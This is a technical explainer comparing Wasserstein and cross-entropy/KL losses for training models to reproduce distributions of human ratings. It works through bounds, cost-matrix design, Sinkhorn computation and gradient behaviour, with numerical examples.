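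Under a different constraint, cross-entropy can give a more accurate mean than $W_1$. Suppose the model predicts a normal distribution with centre $\mu$ and a fixed width $\sigma$. Its negative log-density at a reward $x$ is $(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the cross-entropy, which averages this over the target, is lowest when $\mu$ equals the target's mean of 1.4. If the curve is very narrow, $W_1$ is close to the average of $|x-\mu|$, which is lowest at the median. Half of this target's probability is at 0 and the next outcome is 1, so any centre between 0 and 1 is about equally good, and the mean is wrong by at least about 0.4. This is consistent with the inequality from the previous section, which guarantees an accurate mean only when $W_1$ is small, and here it is large. Minimising $W_1$ therefore does not always give the most accurate mean that a limited model can reach.

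### Scarce and noisy data

Distances might help when examples are few, because if training accounts for 4 being close to 5, the model can learn something about both from an example of either. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, but they put the distances into the target of a KL loss instead of using a Wasserstein loss. If the correct digit is 5, their softened target gives each digit $v$ a probability proportional to $e^{-(v-5)^2}$, which is about 56% for 5, 21% each for 4 and 6, and 1% each for 3 and 7. The full loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a tenth of the KL from the softened target.

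In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on between one and ten linear-regression problems. In each problem, the model had to predict the height of a line at a new position from three points on it. On 1,000 new problems, the average absolute error was lower than with cross-entropy alone at all but one of the training-set sizes. There were also gains with a much larger dataset. When they trained a model on 127,000 examples to locate objects in images, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points on all eight evaluation sets.

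These tasks have a single correct answer, so softening the target does little harm as long as the correct answer stays the most likely one. Softening matters more when the aim is to reproduce disagreement. If every rater gives a 5, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives 5 a probability of 96%, which adds disagreement that the raters didn't have. A Wasserstein loss with the true share of each rating as its target doesn't have this problem.

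Frogner and colleagues tested a true Wasserstein loss with noisy labels. They represented classes as points on a plane and randomly switched training labels to nearby classes, to imitate annotators who confuse similar categories such as Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs. At every noise level, the model trained with the Wasserstein loss made predictions closer to the correct classes than a model trained with the standard logistic loss. The setup favours the Wasserstein loss, because they switched labels to nearby classes and measured success by distance on the same plane.

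Football forecasting provides evidence against losses that use the order of outcomes. A draw lies between a home win and an away win, so forecasters often use the ranked probability score, which is the Cramér distance between a forecast and the actual result. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy on a single result, is better. One of his examples compares forecasts of (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for a home win, a draw and an away win. If a home win is certain, the second forecast gives more probability to the only possible result, yet its ranked probability score is slightly worse, at 0.200 against 0.195. $W_1$ ranks them the same way, at 0.60 against 0.53. The first forecast scores better on both measures because it puts more probability on a draw, which is closer to a home win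 than an away win is, even though a draw cannot happen.

Wheatcroft then simulated one forecaster who knew the true probabilities and another who used inaccurate ones, with probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. When the two forecasters were similar, the logarithmic score identified the better one more often than the ranked probability score did. When they were very different, the two scores did about equally well. We would expect the logarithmic score's advantage from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. The difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

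One forecaster in Wheatcroft's simulations is always perfect, so every proper loss has its minimum at the same forecast. Wheatcroft accepts that these losses often rank imperfect forecasts differently and that the choice of the best one is subjective. His results are therefore good evidence against the idea that using distances always helps to find the true distribution from less data, but they don't show which approximation a limited model should learn.

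Wheatcroft also responds to people who want a score to account for distance because of how they'll use the forecast. Supporters of the ranked probability score had argued that the 0.57 forecast was better for betting against an away win, since it gave the other two results a combined 90% instead of 80%. Wheatcroft replies that someone making that bet should add the two probabilities and score the resulting two-way forecast. Similarly, a developer who needs only the average reward can train a model to predict it. A Wasserstein loss makes more sense when the developer needs the whole distribution, expects some error in it and doesn't know in advance which averages will matter.

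### How far a low KL limits the Wasserstein distance

If costs are bounded, a model with a low enough KL must also have a low $W_1$. The upper bound on $W_1$ for equally spaced ratings extends to any other costs as $W_1\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, where $D$ is the largest cost in the matrix ($K-1$ for equally spaced ratings). *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) proves this for any space with a largest distance.

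The next step is Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. To prove it, collect all the outcomes to which the model gives too little probability into one group. Let $a$ be the group's total probability in the target and $b$ its total in the prediction, so that $a-b=\mathrm{TV}$. The full KL equals the KL between the two-way splits $(a,1-a)$ and $(b,1-b)$, plus a weighted average of the KL divergences within the two parts. Those are never negative, so it is enough to show that

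$$g(b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}-2(a-b)^2\;\ge\;0$$

The function is zero at $b=a$, and its derivative is

$$g'(b)=(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right)$$

Because $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4, the second bracket is never negative. So $g$ falls until $b$ reaches $a$ and rises afterwards, which means that it never goes below zero. Putting the two steps together gives

$$W_1(p,q)\;\le\; D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\; D\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

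For A and B, $D=4$ and the upper bound on $W_1$ from KL is 0.31. The actual $W_1$ values are 0.05 and 0.20, so the bound holds but is loose. For the bound to guarantee a $W_1$ of at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, KL would have to be no more than about 0.0003.

The inequality also holds for averages over many items, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Cross-entropy training that gets close enough to its minimum on every item must therefore bring the average $W_1$ close to zero, even though the loss contains no distances. How close it must get depends on $D$, which is 4 on a five-point scale and 9 on a ten-point scale, so the same KL gives an upper limit on $W_1$ that is more than twice as large on the ten-point scale.

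When rewards are unbounded, there is no largest transport cost. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes Bobkov and Götze's result for this case. $W_1$ is at most a constant times the square root of KL exactly when the logarithm of the average of $e^{tf}$ is at most a constant times $t^2$, with the same constant for every $t$ and every 1-Lipschitz function $f$ with average zero. With forward KL, the averages are under the prediction, so its tails must be roughly as thin as a normal distribution's. If the prediction is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, $W_1$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

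A small $W_1$ puts no limit on KL. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of raters choose an answer, but the model gives it a probability of only $e^{-1/\varepsilon^2}$ and puts the rest of that share on the next answer. $W_1$ is then just under $\varepsilon$, but KL is about $\varepsilon\times 1/\varepsilon^2 = 1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ and $W_1$ go to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $W_1$ is 0.02 and KL is about 50.

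A reverse bound becomes possible if the model gives every answer at least some minimum probability $m$. Gibbs and Su prove that KL is at most $\log(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2/q_i$. No single error exceeds the total variation and the absolute errors sum to twice the total variation, so $\chi^2\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2/m$. On a scale with unit steps, $\mathrm{TV}\le W_1$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\;\log\!\left(1+\frac{2W_1^2}{m}\right)$$

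With $m=0.01$ and $W_1=0.02$, KL cannot exceed 0.077. The limit grows as $m$ falls, and it disappears at $m=0$.

### Small groups

The lack of a reverse bound matters most for uncommon opinions. Suppose the target distribution over five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", is $(0.02, 0.28, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10)$. A model that moves the 2% who strongly disagree into "disagree" has a $W_1$ of 0.02 and an infinite forward KL. The table compares this model with one that gives "strongly disagree" a probability of 0.1%, and with one that keeps it at 2% but moves 10% of respondents from "neutral" to "agree".

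| Prediction | $W_1$ | Forward KL | Forward KL after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% group gets 0% | 0.020 | infinite | 0.033 |
| The 2% group gets 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 10% of respondents move from "neutral" to "agree" | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.033 |

The last column uses a method from *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), which mixes every distribution with 1% of a uniform distribution to keep KL finite. After mixing, the KL penalty for removing the 2% group entirely is about the same as for moving a tenth of respondents by one step. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead adds a small constant to each probability before computing the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of KL. With KL, such a constant would effectively set the penalty for dropping a group, because the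 penalty can be larger when the constant is smaller. The choice of constant therefore matters to researchers who want KL to protect small groups.

KL is sensitive to errors on small groups because it depends on ratios of probabilities. If a model predicts 1% for a group whose true share is 2%, and the missing 1% goes to everyone else in proportion, KL is about 0.0039. If it predicts 49% for a 50% group, KL is about 0.0002. When only two answers are possible, $W_1$ is 0.01 times the distance between them in both cases. KL's sensitivity is useful when an uncommon answer is important. If 2% of raters mark a medical answer as dangerous, a model that predicts 0% misses the warning completely, even though its prediction is only 2 points off.

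For many uses, though, the error in the survey example is minor, because the model still counts the 2% as disagreeing, only less strongly. A 2% share may also be one person in a sample of 50, who may have clicked the wrong button. A loss that weights every rare answer heavily will also give some mistakes that weight.

A small group's influence on $W_1$ is its size times its distance from the nearest available alternative. If 98% of raters give a 5 and 2% give a 1, a model that puts everyone at 5 has a $W_1$ loss of 0.08, four times what it would be if the 2% had given a 4. In the constrained example, minimizing $W_1$ kept the group at a reward of 10 at exactly 10% and shrank the larger group at 1. The groups at risk are those whose answers lie close to a more common answer. Both $W_1$ and cross-entropy compare answers without regard to who gave them, so neither protects a demographic minority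 whose members are only a small part of each answer's total.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports the total variation and Wasserstein distances separately, while *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances with equal weights. Separate figures are more informative because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

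### Choosing the costs

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that choosing between distances such as KL and Wasserstein is arbitrary unless researchers say what properties they need. The same applies to the cost matrix, whose entries are judgments about how bad it is to mistake one answer for another.

Most studies of ordered answers use equal steps between options. Santurkar and colleagues assign the options consecutive whole numbers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) does the same in a competition for systems that predict how annotators disagree. One of its datasets asks whether two questions mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. Moving a vote from −1 to 1 counts as a distance of 2, the same as moving it from 3 to 5, although only the first move crosses zero. Equal steps therefore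 treat a change of verdict as no worse than a change in its strength by the same amount. A designer who considers a change of verdict worse can widen the gap around zero.

Answers outside the scale, such as "Refused", are harder to place. Santurkar and colleagues leave out "Refused" and compare refusal rates separately, which treats refusal as a behaviour rather than an opinion. If 30% of people refuse to answer, the rest split evenly between two options, and a model splits evenly but never refuses, the model's $W_1$ is zero and the error appears only in the comparison of refusal rates. A designer could instead set a cost $c$ between refusing and every other answer, which would make $W_1$ equal to $0.3c$. On a five-point scale, $c$ has to be at least 2 for the costs to be a true distance, because otherwise going from 1 to 5 by way of "Refused" would cost less than going directly.

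Santurkar and colleagues place a final option such as "Neither" or "About the same" at the average position of the other options. If there are two others, at 1 and 2, it goes at 1.5. They therefore treat people who choose it as holding a view halfway between the others, though some of them may have no view. If there are three others, at 1, 2 and 3, the final option goes at 2, the same position as the middle one, so $W_1$ cannot distinguish the two answers.

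When labels have no order, it is unclear whether a loss should use distances between them. Leonardelli and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance only for their two rating scales. For irony labels and for labels that say whether one sentence implies another, they use the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences in probability, adapted where annotators could choose several labels. Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, which the organizers dropped after Rizzi and colleagues found that it had counterintuitive properties. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* uses KL where choices have no natural distance. Setting all distances between labels equal turns $W_1$ into total variation and assumes that every confusion is equally serious, so mistaking "contradicts" for "implies" is no worse than mistaking it for "neither".

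When a target combines several attributes, the designer also has to set an exchange rate. Suppose helpfulness has levels 0, 1 and 2 and harmlessness has levels 0 and 1, which gives six categories like those of Li and colleagues. A simple distance between categories $i$ and $j$ is

$$d(i,j)=|h_i-h_j|+\lambda\,|s_i-s_j|$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $s$ is harmlessness and $\lambda$ says how many levels of helpfulness one level of harmlessness is worth. A large $\lambda$ gives priority to errors about harm, but errors about helpfulness then have relatively little influence on training.

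Comparing the attributes separately would avoid choosing $\lambda$, but it can miss important errors. Suppose half the raters call a response fully helpful and harmless, and the other half call it unhelpful and harmful. A model predicts that half will call it fully helpful and harmful, and the other half unhelpful and harmless. The predicted distribution for each attribute is correct, so separate comparisons show no error, even though no rater holds either predicted opinion. With the combined distance, $W_1$ is the smaller of $\lambda$, from changing everyone's harmlessness rating, and 2, from changing everyone's helpfulness rating.

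The designer could also give each category a single reward and use the differences between rewards as distances. $W_1$ is then an upper bound on the error in expected reward. But if a helpful but harmful answer and an unhelpful but harmless one have the same reward, the distance between them is zero, and the loss does not depend on how the model divides probability between them. A distance of zero makes sense only for answers the designer considers interchangeable, such as two wordings of the same reply.

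Very small costs cause a milder version of the problem. Frogner and colleagues trained digit classifiers with costs of $|i-j|^a$ and rescaled the distances to lie below 1, so a larger $a$ made the costs smaller. As $a$ increased, the predictions spread from the correct digit to its neighbours and approached a uniform distribution.

Designers can also estimate the distances between outcomes from data. To predict tags for photographs, Frogner and colleagues used distances between word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model learns from the contexts in which words appear. With a mixture of Wasserstein loss and KL, the top predicted tags were closer to the nearest true tag than with KL alone. For one photograph with the tags "street", "parade" and "dragon", the mixture suggested "people", "protest" and "parade", while KL alone suggested "music", "car" and "band". But this measure of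 closeness used the same word distances as the loss. More weight on the Wasserstein part sometimes reduced AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy that ignores those distances.

Word vectors would be a risky source of costs for opinions. "Agree" and "disagree" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close together even though the answers are opposites. Treating two answers as close when raters often disagree between them would give the least weight to the most common disagreements, which the model should reproduce. Learning the costs and the predictions together by minimizing $W_1$ is worse still, because the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink every cost to zero. If the designer fixes the sum of the costs, training will shift them onto pairs of answers that the model never confuses.

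## How is a Wasserstein loss computed, and how does it behave in training?

Training requires the value and gradient of the loss for each item. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's outputs, and training uses it to move the network a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Cross-entropy has a one-line formula that gives both. A Wasserstein loss depends on finding the minimum-cost transport plan, so the computer generally has to solve an optimisation problem each time an item comes up in training. The amount of computation depends mainly on the cost matrix.

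### Ordered answers

For answers on a line, $W_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative sums. This takes a few operations per answer, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run a language model. For two samples of $n$ rewards, most of the computation is sorting them.

The gradient is just as cheap. Raising $q_j$ raises the cumulative sum $F_q(k)$ at every $k$ from $j$ upwards, so the slope of the loss with respect to $q_j$ is

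$$g_j=\sum_{k=j}^{K-1}\operatorname{sign}\big(F_q(k)-F_p(k)\big)$$

Prediction B from the five-point example has too much probability at or below each of the ratings 1 to 4, so $g=(4,3,2,1,0)$. Moving a small amount $\delta$ of its probability from rating 1 to rating 5 therefore lowers the loss by $4\delta$.

Another shortcut works for any cost matrix when the target puts all its probability on one outcome $i$, as a majority label does. Only one transport plan then exists, so the loss is the average cost $\sum_j C_{ij}q_j$, as Frogner and colleagues note. The same formula applies to a single vote, although training on single votes introduces its own bias.

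### Exact transport with any cost matrix

Unordered answers, or categories that combine several attributes, usually need the full linear programme. A standard exact method is the network simplex, which starts from any valid plan and improves it by shifting probability around closed loops. Suppose again that 70% of raters approve a response, the model predicts 90%, and the distance between approval and rejection is 1. A poor starting plan, with a cost of 0.4, is

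$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The method first finds prices $f_i$ and $g_j$, like the vendor's prices in the dual problem, that add up to exactly $C_{ij}$ on every route in use. Fixing $f_1=0$ gives $f=(0,1)$ and $g=(0,1)$. On the unused route from "reject" to "reject" these prices add up to 2, although leaving probability in place costs nothing, so the plan can save 2 per unit by using that route. To keep all the totals right, the method adds the same amount to both diagonal entries and subtracts it from the other two. It can shift 0.1 before an entry reaches zero, which lowers the cost by 0.2:

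$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0\\0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new prices are $f=(0,1)$ and $g=(0,-1)$. They don't exceed the cost on any route, so the plan is optimal.

This problem is tiny for five answers. For $K$ outcomes and a general cost matrix, however, *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) reports that the computing time of exact methods grows as $K^3\log K$ or faster, so doubling the number of outcomes multiplies the work by more than eight. At the time, computing one distance between two distributions over a few hundred outcomes could take several seconds, and training requires millions of these computations.

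The final prices $g$ are also the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. Whether prices are acceptable depends only on the costs, so prices that are optimal for a prediction $q$ remain acceptable for any other prediction $q'$. Since the loss is the highest acceptable bill,

$$L_C(p,q')\;\ge\;\sum_i f_ip_i+\sum_j g_jq'_j\;=\;L_C(p,q)+\sum_j g_j(q'_j-q_j)$$

The loss therefore never falls below a flat surface with slope $g$ that touches it at $q$. Where the loss is smooth, its gradient is the only slope with this property. In the example, $g=(0,-1)$ means that moving probability from approval to rejection lowers the loss, which is correct because the model predicts too much approval. Adding the same constant to every $g_j$ has no effect, because changes in the probabilities sum to zero.

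### Sinkhorn iterations

Cuturi's faster method adds a term that rewards plans for spreading probability over many routes:

$$\min_P\;\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

The number $\varepsilon>0$ is the regularisation strength (Cuturi uses $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$). Setting the derivative to zero under the marginal constraints shows that the best plan has the form

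$$P_{ij}=u_i\,G_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad G_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

so the $K^2$ unknown entries reduce to $2K$ positive factors. The rows must add up to $p$ and the columns to $q$. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every $v_j=1$ and alternates between these two requirements:

$$u_i\leftarrow\frac{p_i}{\sum_jG_{ij}v_j},\qquad v_j\leftarrow\frac{q_j}{\sum_iG_{ij}u_i}$$

Each update corrects one set of totals and disturbs the other, but the disturbances shrink. In the 70/30 example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the first pass gives $u=(0.617,0.264)$ and $v=(1.380,0.288)$. The columns are then correct, but the rows add up to 0.875 and 0.125. After four passes they add up to 0.705 and 0.295, and the plan settles at

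$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.694&0.006\\0.206&0.094\end{pmatrix}$$

Its transport cost is 0.212 instead of the exact 0.2, because a little probability now moves in each direction. The cost rises to 0.257 at $\varepsilon=1$. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the cost approaches 0.34 and the plan approaches $P_{ij}=p_iq_j$, which does not depend on the costs. Since $\varepsilon$ has the same units as the costs, a value that is small on a ten-point scale can be large if the designer rescales all distances to lie below 1.

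Each pass takes two multiplications of a vector by the matrix $G$. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this very quickly, and can handle many items at once if the items share a cost matrix. In Cuturi's tests on large problems, Sinkhorn was more than 100,000 times faster than the exact solvers on the same processor, and a GPU made it about another ten times faster. Those tests used the solvers available in 2013 and stopped Sinkhorn at a loose tolerance. On images of digits, the approximate distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even with weak regularisation.

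Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, later proved that for a fixed accuracy, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of entries in the cost matrix, $K^2$. Greater accuracy requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ and more passes. According to Peyré and Cuturi, the number of passes grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ in easy cases and exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$ in hard ones.

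| Method | Costs it handles | Work per item | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sums | Distances along a line | About $K$ operations | Exact |
| Network simplex | Any | At least about $K^3\log K$ | Exact |
| Sinkhorn | Any | About $2K^2$ multiplications per pass, often 10 to 20 passes | Smooth, but for a slightly different loss |

For ratings and most survey questions, there is no reason to use anything but cumulative sums. Sinkhorn is useful for hundreds or thousands of unordered outcomes, as long as the costs fit in memory. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need ten billion costs. Research continues on exact solvers (*Block Coordinate Descent Network Simplex Methods for Optimal Transport*, 2025) and on faster convergence for Sinkhorn (*Accelerating Sinkhorn Algorithm with Sparse Newton Iterations*, 2024).

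### The blur and how to remove it

Regularisation also changes which prediction has the lowest loss. If the model can choose $q$ freely, the column totals no longer constrain the plan, and each row spreads its probability in proportion to $G_{ij}$. The best prediction is then a blurred copy of the target:

$$q_j=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{G_{ij}}{\sum_l G_{il}}$$

Suppose every rater gives a response a 5 on the five-point scale. With $\varepsilon=1$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts only 64% for a 5 and 23% for a 4.

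The entropy term probably explains why predictions in Frogner and colleagues' digit experiment spread out towards a uniform distribution as the costs shrank. With exact transport, any positive costs would still make the correct digit the best prediction. With an entropy term of fixed strength, the best prediction is proportional to $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, which becomes uniform as the costs go to zero.

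*Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) replaces the entropy penalty with $\varepsilon$ times the KL divergence between the plan and $p_iq_j$. For fixed $p$ and $q$, both penalties give the same optimal plan, because the two objectives differ only by $\varepsilon[H(p)+H(q)]$. That difference depends on $q$, so the gradients with respect to $q$ differ. Up to a constant, the gradient is $\varepsilon\log v_j$ with the entropy penalty and $\varepsilon\log(v_j/q_j)$ with the KL penalty.

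The entropy and KL penalties push predictions in opposite directions. For a target of 70% approval, the entropy penalty lowers the best prediction to $(0.7+0.3\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa=e^{-1/\varepsilon}$. The KL penalty raises it to $(0.7-0.3\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$, capped at 1.

| $\varepsilon$ | Best prediction, entropy penalty | Best prediction, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
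| 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 1.000 |

A strong KL penalty therefore teaches the model to predict that everyone approves, as majority labels do. Feydy and colleagues saw this shrinkage when they used gradients to move 5,000 points on a line towards a target distribution, and the points settled into a narrower version of it. A developer who uses a library for this loss should check which penalty it applies.

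Their remedy is the debiased Sinkhorn divergence. If $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ is the regularised loss, it is

$$S_\varepsilon(p,q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(p,q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(p,p)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(q,q)$$

The entropies of $p$ and $q$ cancel, so both penalties give the same result (*Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, 2020). Feydy and colleagues prove that, for every $\varepsilon$, $S_\varepsilon$ is never negative, is zero only when $p=q$, and is convex in each distribution. The theorem requires the matrix $G$ to be positive definite, which is true for distances along a scale but not for every hand-written cost matrix. A designer can test this by checking that all the eigenvalues of $G$ are positive.

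$S_\varepsilon$ approaches the exact transport cost as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and, for answers on a line, the Cramér distance as $\varepsilon$ grows. In the 70/30 example, the large-$\varepsilon$ limit is $0.34-0.21-0.09=0.04$, the square of the 0.2 error in the cumulative sum. The correction terms add only modest computation. The term with only $p$ doesn't affect the gradient, and Feydy and colleagues report that a symmetric version of the updates usually solves the correction terms in three passes.

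### Numerical stability

Very small values of $\varepsilon$ can make the updates fail. For example, if every rater gives a 5 and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the entry of $G$ for scores 5 and 1, which are a distance of 4 apart, is $e^{-133}$, or about $10^{-58}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the update for $v_1$ divides by zero.

The standard fix is to store the prices $f_i=\varepsilon\log u_i$ and $g_j=\varepsilon\log v_j$ instead of the factors. The first update becomes

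$$f_i\leftarrow\varepsilon\log p_i-\varepsilon\log\sum_j e^{(g_j-C_{ij})/\varepsilon}$$

and the update for $g_j$ has the same form. Software subtracts the largest exponent before adding up the terms, so at least one of them equals 1 and the sum cannot vanish. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the update turns into $f_i=\min_j(C_{ij}-g_j)$, the highest price that the exact dual allows.

Feydy and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 passes when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.05 and the outcomes lie in a unit square. They advise against differentiating through all the passes, which automatic differentiation would do by default. Reading the gradient from the final prices took a half to a third of the time in their tests, but the result is correct only if the passes have converged. For smaller $\varepsilon$, Peyré and Cuturi describe methods that start with strong regularisation and gradually reduce it.

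### The gradient after the softmax

Training changes the probabilities only through the logits, the numbers $z_k$ that go into the softmax. Raising $z_k$ raises $q_k$ at a rate of $q_k(1-q_k)$ and lowers every other $q_j$ at a rate of $q_jq_k$. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial z_k}=q_kg_k-q_k\sum_j q_jg_j=q_k\Big(g_k-\sum_jq_jg_j\Big)$$

The same formula works for cross-entropy, whose slope with respect to $q_j$ is $-p_j/q_j$:

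$$\frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_k}=q_k\Big(-\frac{p_k}{q_k}+\sum_jp_j\Big)=q_k-p_k$$

When the model gives an answer too little probability, cross-entropy's slope grows as $1/q_k$ and cancels the factor $q_k$ from the softmax. The Wasserstein slopes cannot do this, because two prices $g_k$ and $g_j$ differ by no more than the distance between the outcomes. If $D$ is the largest distance, every part of the Wasserstein gradient satisfies

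$$\left|\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial z_k}\right|\le D\,q_k(1-q_k)$$

This limit doesn't depend on the target, so a model that is almost certain of one answer gets almost no correction, even if that answer is completely wrong.

The table shows the size of each logit's gradient for different predictions when half of raters approve a response and the distance between the two answers is 1.

| Predicted approval | Gradient of $W_1$ | Gradient of cross-entropy |
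|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.400 |
| 0.293 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| 0.490 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

If gradient descent adjusts the two logits directly with a step size of 1, cross-entropy moves the prediction from 0.001 to above 0.4 in eight steps, while $W_1$ takes about 500. Sinkhorn with the entropy penalty and $\varepsilon=0.1$ doesn't help much, since its first gradient is only 0.0016. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, can take larger steps when all gradients are small, but confidently wrong items still have little influence in a batch that also contains larger gradients.

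This matters most when training starts from a language model that already puts nearly all its probability on one option. A new output layer usually starts with more even predictions, where the two gradients are similar in size. Weak corrections can be useful if the surprising vote was a mistake, because one bad label cannot move a confident model far.

The problem comes from combining $W_1$ with a softmax over fixed categories. If a model instead outputs $n$ reward values, $W_1$ pairs them with $n$ target values in sorted order, and its slope for each reward that differs from its target is $\pm1/n$, however far apart the two are.

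The bottom rows of the table show the opposite problem. Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target, but the gradient of $W_1$ stays at about 0.25 and then changes sign at the target, because $W_1=|q-0.5|$ has a kink at its minimum. With a fixed step size of 1, the prediction ends up jumping back and forth across the target by about 0.12. A step size of 0.1 reduces the jump to about 0.012, and a step size that shrinks during training removes it. On a scale with more categories, $W_1$ has a kink wherever the two cumulative sums are equal.

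The losses also differ in overall shape. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q)=\log\sum_je^{z_j}-\sum_jp_jz_j$$

which is convex, so the loss at the midpoint between two sets of logits is never more than the average of the losses at the ends. $W_1$ is convex in the probabilities but not in the logits. In the two-answer example, a logit difference of −6.9 gives a loss of 0.499 and a difference of 0 gives a loss of 0. Halfway between them, the loss is 0.469, well above the average of 0.25.

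When the logits for a single item can vary freely, this shape produces long plateaus but no false minima. The Wasserstein loss can have false minima once many items share parameters, even in a linear model, where cross-entropy has none. In a deep network, either loss can have them.

### The 2015 Wasserstein loss

Frogner and colleagues believed they were the first to use the Wasserstein distance as a loss for supervised learning. They added an entropy penalty, ran Sinkhorn's algorithm, and computed the gradient from $\log u$, where $u$ in their notation is the scaling vector for the prediction.

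They also extended the loss to outputs that don't sum to 1, as can happen in image segmentation, where the size of the object varies. Their version replaces the marginal constraints with penalties for differences between the plan's totals and the target and prediction. If $r_j$ is the plan's total for outcome $j$ and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty on the prediction's side, the gradient with respect to $q_j$ is $\gamma(1-r_j/q_j)$. The updates converged in their tests, but they had no general proof of convergence. Researchers now call such problems unbalanced optimal transport, and *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applies exact methods to them.

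Preference models don't need this extension, because shares of raters always sum to 1, but it does reduce the softmax problem. If the plan still has to match the target exactly, the gradient for logit $k$ becomes $\gamma(q_k-r_k)$, which has the same form as cross-entropy's. In the two-answer example with $\gamma=0.1$ and no entropy term, this gradient is 0.05 in size when the prediction is 0.001, about 50 times the ordinary Wasserstein gradient. A low $\gamma$ has this effect because it lets the plan leave part of the error unmatched, which also makes the loss less sensitive to distance.

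The paper's main theoretical result is a learning bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model that minimises the average $W_1$ on $N$ training examples has an expected $W_1$ on new examples of at most

$$\text{(lowest expected } W_1 \text{ in the model class)}+32KD\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the model class can fit random signs on $N$ examples, and it shrinks as $N$ grows for common kinds of model. The bound shows that more data eventually helps, but it is too loose to predict how much data a developer needs. On a five-point scale with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is about 0.10. The bound also assumes that training finds the lowest loss on the training set, which may not happen when the loss is non-convex. It applies to the distance to the recorded labels, which may come from very few raters.

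In their largest experiment, Frogner and colleagues predicted tags for Flickr photographs. They chose 1,000 descriptive tags and random sets of 10,000 images each for training and testing. They trained a linear model on features from an image network for 100,000 steps, with 100 images per step and ten Sinkhorn passes per image. With 1,000 outcomes, ten passes take about 20 million multiplications. Exact transport scales as $K^3\log K$, which is about 7 billion for $K = 1{,}000$, so it would have been far slower.

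Training with the combined loss $W+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $W$ is the regularised transport loss, gave top tags that were closer to the true tags than those from KL alone. This held even on a harder version of the data, in which the researchers kept only one tag from each group of similar tags. The paper plots these scores without listing their values.

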